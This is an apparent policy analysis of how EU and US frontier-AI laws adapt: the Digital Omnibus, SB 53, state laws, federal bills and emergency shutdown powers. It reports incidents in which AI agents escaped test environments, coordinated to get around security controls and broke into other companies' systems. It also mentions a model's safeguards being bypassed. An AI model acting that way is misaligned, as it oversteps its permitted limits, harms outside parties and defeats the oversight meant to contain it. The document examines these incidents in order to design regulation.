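The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, shows how fast the EU can change it when it has to. The Omnibus took just over eight months, while the original Act took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025, and Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26, 2026. Observers expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that a disagreement over the Act's list of product safety laws delayed it. Negotiators agreed on May 7. After the final votes, recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) and in the law itself, the Omnibus took effect on July 27.

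Negotiators were working against a deadline, as most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on August 2, six days later. To save time, the EU had the Omnibus enter into force on the third day after publication, instead of the twentieth as with the original Act. The Commission also skipped a formal impact assessment because it said the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no real policy options to compare. It published a staff paper on costs and benefits instead.

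The Omnibus postponed the duties because the EU was not ready to apply them. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, describes the same delays. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

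The European Commission wanted to tie the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only postponed the problem.

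The same law added two prohibitions, which have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider violates the bans if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user violates them only by using a system to make such material.

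The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include these prohibitions. Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, which caused an international scandal. The timing makes it likely that the scandal contributed to the bans, although the law's recitals refer more generally to the spread of "nudification" applications and name no company or incident. If the scandal was the main cause, the bans began to apply about eleven months after it. There was no quicker way to add them, because the Commission can't extend the list of prohibited practices by delegated act.

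### Is the Act's adaptation optional and one-directional?

Schrepel (2025) argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the EU has become better at detecting change than at responding to it. Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptivity. About three-quarters of the laws require some collection of data on their effects. But six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make revision optional, and only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight.

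Schrepel supports this with two claims about the AI Act's wording, but both are wrong. Article 112(10) says the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose revisions. Schrepel says it reads "may" and ought to read "shall". Article 7(3) allows the Commission to remove a high-risk use from Annex III if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Schrepel says Article 7 only lets the Commission add uses. The Omnibus amended neither article, so the 2026 changes can't explain these discrepancies.

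The broader argument about discretion is still sound. A duty to act "if necessary" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom when the Commission also decides what is necessary, as it does with the compute threshold. The claim that adaptation runs in one direction is less convincing, though the Act does make it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them by delegated act. Under Article 6, for instance, the Commission must delete an exemption from the high-risk category if reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It may, but need not, add an exemption if similar evidence shows that some systems on the list are harmless. Legislators can do either through a full amendment, and the Omnibus both loosened the rules by postponing duties and tightened them by adding prohibitions.

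Schrepel recommends keeping fundamental principles in the main law and changing technical thresholds, including compute limits, through secondary measures. The Act already handles compute this way, so the Commission's slowness in using its powers is a bigger problem than how powers are divided. Schrepel would also let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society start a review, which could help when the Commission neglects a threshold. The Commission's monopoly on proposing amendments matters less once it has proposed one, because Parliament and the Council can then add measures it did not propose, as they did with the two prohibitions.

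### Do the existing powers cover AI agents?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke out of tests and reached real computer systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission answered calls for new safeguards by saying the EU already has "everything in place". The Commission argues that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The AI Office can also restrict or recall a model on the EU market.

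Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers when a developer is still testing a model. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market or into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that moment, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer might test an unreleased agent in what it believes is a closed environment, and the agent might get out and enter another company's servers. It is unclear whether the exemption would still apply, because the developer never planned a real-world test but the agent had real-world effects.

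Other critics think the powers exist but doubt that the AI Office can use them well. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act in Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office can already get access to models, run its own evaluations and require companies to reduce risks. He thinks it needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called the Commission's requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

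One incident partly supports both sides. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had then failed to submit a report that the Act required. The Act's reporting rules did cover the incident, which compares well with California, which said that the Hugging Face hack fell short of its reporting threshold. But a duty to report is of limited use if a leading developer does not comply with it.

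Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that removing a model from the market would prevent the next incident. A company can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down one model and use another. Pandit wants regulators to specify the measures they could require, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem.

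The Omnibus may make this easier for agents that are already on the market. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. If the AI Office opens an investigation, the company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. A promise to keep an agent offline could therefore become enforceable without a change to the Act. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially. A start-up's agent built on another company's model would generally stay under national supervision.

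Testing before release is harder to deal with. The Commission could quickly issue guidelines interpreting the exemption in Article 2(8), and in its 2025 proposal it promised guidance on the Act's research exemptions, with medicine as the main example. But guidelines cannot extend the law, so if the courts decided that an escape from a private test fell outside the Act, closing the gap would take a full amendment.

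## How have American AI rules changed since the incidents of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 have led to investigations, recommendations and bills, but by early December they had not changed what California requires of frontier developers. Its definition of a reportable incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack, is still in force. The legislators who passed SB 53 in 2025 expected it to need updating, and at one stage they planned to let a state official update part of it without new legislation.

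### How SB 53 provides for its own updating

SB 53 leaves updates to the legislature, which California's Department of Technology advises each year on which models and companies the law should cover. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the law from a database of AI laws, the department must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also follow any federal definition, as far as it fits the act's purposes.

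If the legislature agrees with a recommendation, it has to pass a bill. Under the state constitution, neither house can normally act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. An ordinary statute then takes effect on the first January 1 that comes at least 90 days after enactment. If the department recommended a new compute threshold on January 1, 2027 and the governor signed the bill in June, the threshold would apply from January 2028. Legislators can make an urgent statute take effect at once if two-thirds of the members of each house vote for it.

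The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a faster route in the July 2025 draft of the bill. The state's Attorney General could have updated the definition of a "large developer" by regulation every year, and the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force only until the first such regulation. The Attorney General would have weighed almost the same criteria that the Department of Technology now weighs, such as whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it.

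The Attorney General could use this power to cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller companies, or companies well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The power would still have been enough to cover a rich company that trains a model to match the leading ones with fewer than 10^26 operations, a gap that Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs has since exposed.

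By September 11, 2025, the bill no longer let the Attorney General decide which companies it applied to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee did not record which of them objected to the Attorney General's power, or why. One plausible reason is that in the July draft only the Attorney General could sue for penalties, so the same office would have decided which companies the law covered and enforced it against them.

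*Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), his office's announcement of the signing, lists the yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness." That heading overstates the procedure, because nobody has to act on the recommendations.

### New York and Illinois

New York gave more power to its regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. According to *The new frontier*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, legislators introduced the amendment in January and Hochul signed it in March, bringing the law close to California's. New York therefore revised its frontier AI law about three months after enacting it and nine months before it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

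New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists updating definitions among the office's tasks. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days, so the office could make a change in months without waiting for a legislative session. However, it can't go beyond the powers in the act, and companies could challenge a rule that contradicted the act's wording.

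Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously in May, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law was the first in any state to require outside audits. KPMG identifies the agency that will administer the act but lists no power for it to revise the act's definitions, which would leave that job to the legislature.

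California, New York and Illinois have another way to change what developers must do. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can recognise a federal standard that is about as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it does, breaking that standard counts as breaking state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. If a recognised federal standard improved, so would the duties of developers who had chosen it, without any state amendment. But because the choice is the developer's, a state can't use these clauses to impose a stricter rule on a company that doesn't want one.

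*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish a safety framework needs few updates, but the definitions of who has this duty and what counts as an incident need them much more often.

### The incidents

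In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. According to the lawyer Goli Mahdavi in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), hundreds of agents had coordinated and got around security controls. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

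Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

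The California governor's office refers to dozens of incidents, while Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that one account puts the number in the tens of thousands. The larger figure probably includes many events that harmed nobody outside the laboratory. The legal definition matters so much because "incident" can mean either an agent probing the edge of its test environment or one breaking into a stranger's server.

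SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a frontier model counts only if someone is killed or injured, and a cyberattack counts only if the harm reaches the act's threshold for a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can easily fall outside this definition.

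The July 2025 draft was broader because it included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. A hacked company usually has to pay for investigation and repairs, so OpenAI would arguably have had to report the Hugging Face incident under that wording. Legislators removed the wording within a week or so of passing the law, in the same September package that ended the Attorney General's updating power. That power was the quickest way to correct the law's scope, although it would not have extended to the definition of an incident.

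### What officials have done since

The first legal responses came from state attorneys general, who used existing laws. On August 3, fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce, and California's issued one at the end of September. These laws cover deceiving consumers or mishandling personal data by any means, so they apply even though they weren't written with AI agents in mind. They are less useful for near misses, because a company that comes close to causing a disaster without hacking or deceiving anyone has little liability under them.

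| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A federal executive order sets up a framework for frontier developers to work with the government | Voluntary |
| July 6 | Illinois enacts its frontier AI law, which legislators had passed before the Hugging Face news | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
| August 3 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | Request under existing law |
| August 20 | Alabama issues a subpoena to OpenAI | Binding on OpenAI |
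| September | California enacts laws on independent verification organisations and AI auditors | Binding, with implementation due in 2027 |
| September 18 | Newsom signs an executive order on AI safety | Binding on state agencies only |
| September 30 | California issues a subpoena to OpenAI | Binding on OpenAI |
| By October 9 | Senator Maria Cantwell sets out a federal framework | Proposed |
| November 18 | California publishes its recommendations | Proposed |
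| November | Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will move quickly on legislation in January | Promised |
| December 7 | California legislators introduce AB 1 and SB 27 | Proposed |

### California's next law

Newsom's order could not change SB 53, because a governor can direct state agencies but cannot amend a statute. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to assess four possible changes to state law:

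- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a way to shut frontier models down;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control of the kind recently reported.

Some of these ideas had appeared in SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability and outside audits. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that the governor changed course as public alarm grew and floated a special legislative session. Having a rejected bill to draw on probably helped the agency finish within two months.

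The agency went beyond the four questions and recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or act under existing powers.

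The two main bills followed on the first day of the new legislative session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would make developers assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally, and would have state-assigned evaluators oversee the largest companies. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, which concerns the pace of development, would require developers to publish each month how they divide their computing resources between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, could then limit the computation used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share of computing resources for reducing risk.

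SB 27 would let an executive agency revise limits on research itself as the technology changed. That is far more discretion than the power legislators took from the Attorney General in 2025, which would only have let the Attorney General decide which companies had to publish documents and report incidents. Companies that objected to that power are likely to object to SB 27 too, although some in the industry now want stricter rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define safe limits for AI development in law in 2027.

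Lawmakers could vote on the two bills as early as January 7, 2027. If the bills pass as ordinary statutes that year, they will take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after the Hugging Face hack became public. With a two-thirds vote, they could take effect much sooner.

### Federal proposals

Before the incidents, the federal government relied on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers. According to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, the framework uses classified benchmarks to define which models it covers. Officials can change a secret test quickly, and developers can't easily train models to pass it, but outsiders can't check whether it still works.

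The administration has tried to override state AI regulation as well as deregulate nationally, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Kuang reports that, after the incidents, Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the proposal that matters most for California. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its sponsors had not introduced it by December 7. Newsweek reports that if Congress passed it as drafted, it might clash with some of the testing and control rules California is considering. The consumer protection laws behind the August letter would probably survive, because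 they are not specifically about AI models.

Congress can override state laws expressly, as this draft would, or by implication, when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one. The states' clauses on accepting federal standards don't protect against express override, but they help against implied override, since a developer that can satisfy both governments by following one rule has a weaker argument that the laws conflict.

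Supporters of a single federal law object to the cost and confusion of different rules in each state. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a single federal framework should replace the states' rules. This would help companies, although the three existing state laws are already similar. But only Congress or a federal agency could then correct a mistake, and states have so far been quicker. New York amended its act within about three months, and California went from an executive order to bills in less than twelve weeks.

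Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

### How a federal agency can issue a rule at once

A federal agency can make a binding rule only if a statute gives it the power. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency with that power can skip the usual consultation for "good cause", when consultation would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must explain its reasons in the rule. It can also waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect if it has good cause for that.

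Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which is binding as soon as it takes effect. They invite comments afterwards, and are then supposed to consider them and decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the rule. Despite its name, an interim final rule normally has no expiry date and can stay in force for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

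Courts can strike down a rule if they think the agency had time to consult. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim final rule that let truck engine makers keep selling engines that exceeded an emissions limit if they paid a penalty. The agency acted mainly because one manufacturer, Navistar, was about to run out of the credits it needed to sell its engines. A federal appeals court threw the rule out because one company's trouble was not an emergency. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an interim final rule that required staff at many health facilities to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The government wanted the rule in force before winter, and the Court did not think that taking two months to write it showed a lack of urgency.

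If Congress had already given an agency the power to define reportable AI incidents, the agency could have required developers in August 2026 to report every escape from a test environment, effective the same week. It could have collected comments during the autumn and published a corrected version in the new year. If it had waited until December to issue the rule, its claim to be acting in an emergency would have been weaker, though perhaps not hopeless. In 2004 an appeals court upheld an aviation security rule that the government had issued without consultation sixteen months after the September 11 attacks.

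Some agencies can skip consultation without showing good cause. Congress has exempted export controls from the act's consultation requirements, which is one reason the Commerce Department could tighten its rules on AI chips so quickly in 2023. But an exemption like this doesn't help an agency that lacks authority over AI developers.

### Can agencies use old statutes instead?

Without a new AI law, an agency might try to regulate AI under an old one. This became harder in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but was unclear about who should pay for them in that fishery.

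For forty years, courts had handled such gaps under a doctrine named after a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. The agency could later change its interpretation. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has held it ever since. A new interpretation written for a new technology meets neither condition.

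The Federal Communications Commission changed its legal classification of broadband in 2015, then reversed itself in 2017 and again in 2024. Courts upheld the first two changes under the old doctrine of deference to agencies. In January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the third, because it no longer had to defer to the agency and thought the agency's reading was wrong. Companies gain stability, since a new administration can't reinterpret a statute so easily, but the agency loses a way to respond when technology changes and Congress does not act.

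Reporting rules for AI could run into the same problem. The Biden administration's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defence, to make developers report on their largest training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department finished the rule. If an agency tried again under the same statute, it would have to persuade a judge that the best reading of a law about defence production allows it to require continuing safety reports from AI companies.

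Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by explicitly giving an agency discretion. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still leave a definition to an agency, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Congress could define a frontier model as one that meets criteria an agency sets by regulation, which would fit Maldonado's proposal for a capability-based definition that federal experts keep up to date. The decision does not affect New York's new office, because it concerns federal agencies and state courts interpret state laws by their own methods.

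### Is there enough evidence to act?

The choice of procedure reflects an older disagreement about when to regulate at all. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 put much of it into law.

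*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, and may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce both risks by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose what they do. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to create the approach as a co-leader of the California report, and has since joined Anthropic.

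Supporters of the new recommendations reply that the evidence now exists. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on them, said that the cafeteria at a frontier developer gets more oversight than the company's models. Becerra said trust must be earned through "verification, not pinky promises". Newsroom America reported both comments.

The critics are right that nobody needs another year of reports to learn that AI agents can escape a test and break into other companies' systems. The incidents also exposed a flaw in how SB 53 gathers evidence. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the summary could leave out the Hugging Face hack, which did the most to start the current debate.

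This is a reason to widen the definition soon, which both camps support. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A broader reporting duty imposes little burden and is easy to narrow if it brings in too many trivial reports.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how to limit recursive self-improvement. They show that developers sometimes fail to contain their models, but not how much automated research is safe or whether a cap on computation would control it. A badly chosen limit could go out of date, as the compute thresholds did. But Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If so, a legislature that waited for the first clear case before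 drafting a law would probably finish too late.

Under SB 27, monthly reports would show how much computation each company devotes to research and to reducing risk. If the figures became alarming, the Office of Emergency Services could set limits without waiting for another statute. But the reports would help only if officials knew which figures were alarming, and nobody has yet established that.

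## Who can act in an emergency, before any rule is rewritten?

In the EU, the Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous general-purpose model. No American law gives officials a power designed for that purpose, though several American proposals would. Even so, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

Stopping a present danger is a different task from changing the rules. If a model is breaking into hospital computers, someone has to switch it off or cut its internet access within hours or days, which requires an order to one company about one model. A rule about such models that binds every developer requires evidence from many companies and may stand for years, so months of consultation are easier to justify. An emergency order allows time for that work, but the law is the same as before once the order ends.

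### What an emergency power needs

An official needs several things to use an emergency power well:

- a stated trigger, so that everyone knows in advance what justifies an order;
- a named decision-maker, so that nobody loses days working out who is in charge;
- information from the developer, and some way to check it;
- a tested way to carry out the order, which means that engineers have practised shutting the model down and know what else will stop working;
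- an expiry date, after which the order lapses unless someone justifies it again;
- quick review by a court, because a company that wins its case a year later has still lost a year of business.

The trigger is probably the hardest of these to write. A threshold based on deaths is easy to apply but may be reached too late. A phrase like "serious danger" can cover a threat that nobody foresaw, but officials have to decide under pressure what it means. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post for risk managers, recommends that companies write down observable signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and name the person who must respond to each. It also recommends rehearsing a shutdown on paper and then, where feasible, for real.

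A developer ordered to shut down a model can do so if the model runs only on servers the developer controls. But if the developer has published the model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and the order will not shut those down.

### The improvised shutdown of June 2026

The American government has already forced one shutdown without an emergency power over AI. By Anthropic's account, officials learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, a general-use model. The model could then find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real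 time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

The department acted quickly and didn't wait for a disaster. But export law governs who receives a technology, so the order divided users by nationality, although the concern was what the model could do. An order aimed at the danger might have required Anthropic to block only hacking tasks. Congress has also exempted export controls from most ordinary provisions on court review, so Anthropic would have had little chance of a quick ruling. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as a sign that the government had no settled procedure for such cases.

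### What the Commission can do

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Act gives the Commission powers of increasing severity.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, for instance through the interface that customers use or by examining source code. It can do this to judge whether the provider is complying when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall also aims to disable the model for people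 who already have it.

A provider that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to hand over information, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The EU therefore has a named decision-maker and strong rights to information, but its test for when to act is less satisfactory. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction or recall, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The most drastic measures have the vaguest test, although EU law also requires them to be proportionate. The article sets no expiry date either.

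A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the measure in the EU's General Court and ask the court's president to suspend it until the court rules.

Lack of evidence may be the main constraint in an emergency. The 36-person unit that Stan described could probably handle one urgent case by putting most other work aside, but it would depend heavily on what the developer told it in the first days. OpenAI's failure to file a required report after the RubyGems incident shows how unreliable that source can be.

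### American proposals

California's SB 53 requires developers to alert officials to imminent dangers within 24 hours, but the alert gives officials no power to stop the model. The bill's July 2025 draft asked developers to disclose how they would keep the ability to shut a model down. A California Assembly analysis called this "a disclosure requirement only". SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to have that ability.

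California's November 2026 report recommends requiring companies to develop verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor's summary does not define an emergency.

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act a day after California's report. It includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement does not define that danger, but Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text. Senate negotiators have also been working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

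Two House bills are more specific. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order developers to take any of these steps, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients.

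| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| California's report | Recommendation | The state | An emergency, undefined |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger", undefined |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control, with a federal cybersecurity agency writing the detailed rules |
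| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk", defined |

The FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has the most complete procedure. On a preliminary determination, the secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted.

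The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A provisional order followed by a final one would last up to 135 days, and one renewal would bring the total to 225. That would leave some time to write a lasting rule, though not much if Congress has to pass it.

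Information would come partly from independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that the largest developers would have to hire. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, so this bill would cover escapes that SB 53 misses.

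The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk, in nearly the same terms as California, as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers in October uses the same figures and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics objected that technology companies would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable.

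That objection is partly mistaken about this kind of trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would need to find a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm on that scale, so nobody would have to die first. The threshold is still high. If a model stole $100 million from each of twenty banks in separate incidents, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

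The bill's scope is a more serious weakness. An order could cover only a frontier model. Under the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that status depends on training compute, and the summary puts the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that. If one of these smaller models became dangerous, the secretary could not use this power to stop it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

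The bill would also be the federal government's only means of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the June export order, although officials might claim to be acting on other grounds. The exclusivity rule applies only to federal officials, and the July text's limits on state law cover transparency, audits and incident reports, so California could perhaps keep its own shutdown power.

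The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no way to make sure that an order will work. The Kill Switch Act would add one by fining a company without a working switch up to $2 million a day. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for each violation. At that rate, the fines would reach $600 million in 30 days, which is the EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover.

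### The 737 MAX: a fast order that was too weak

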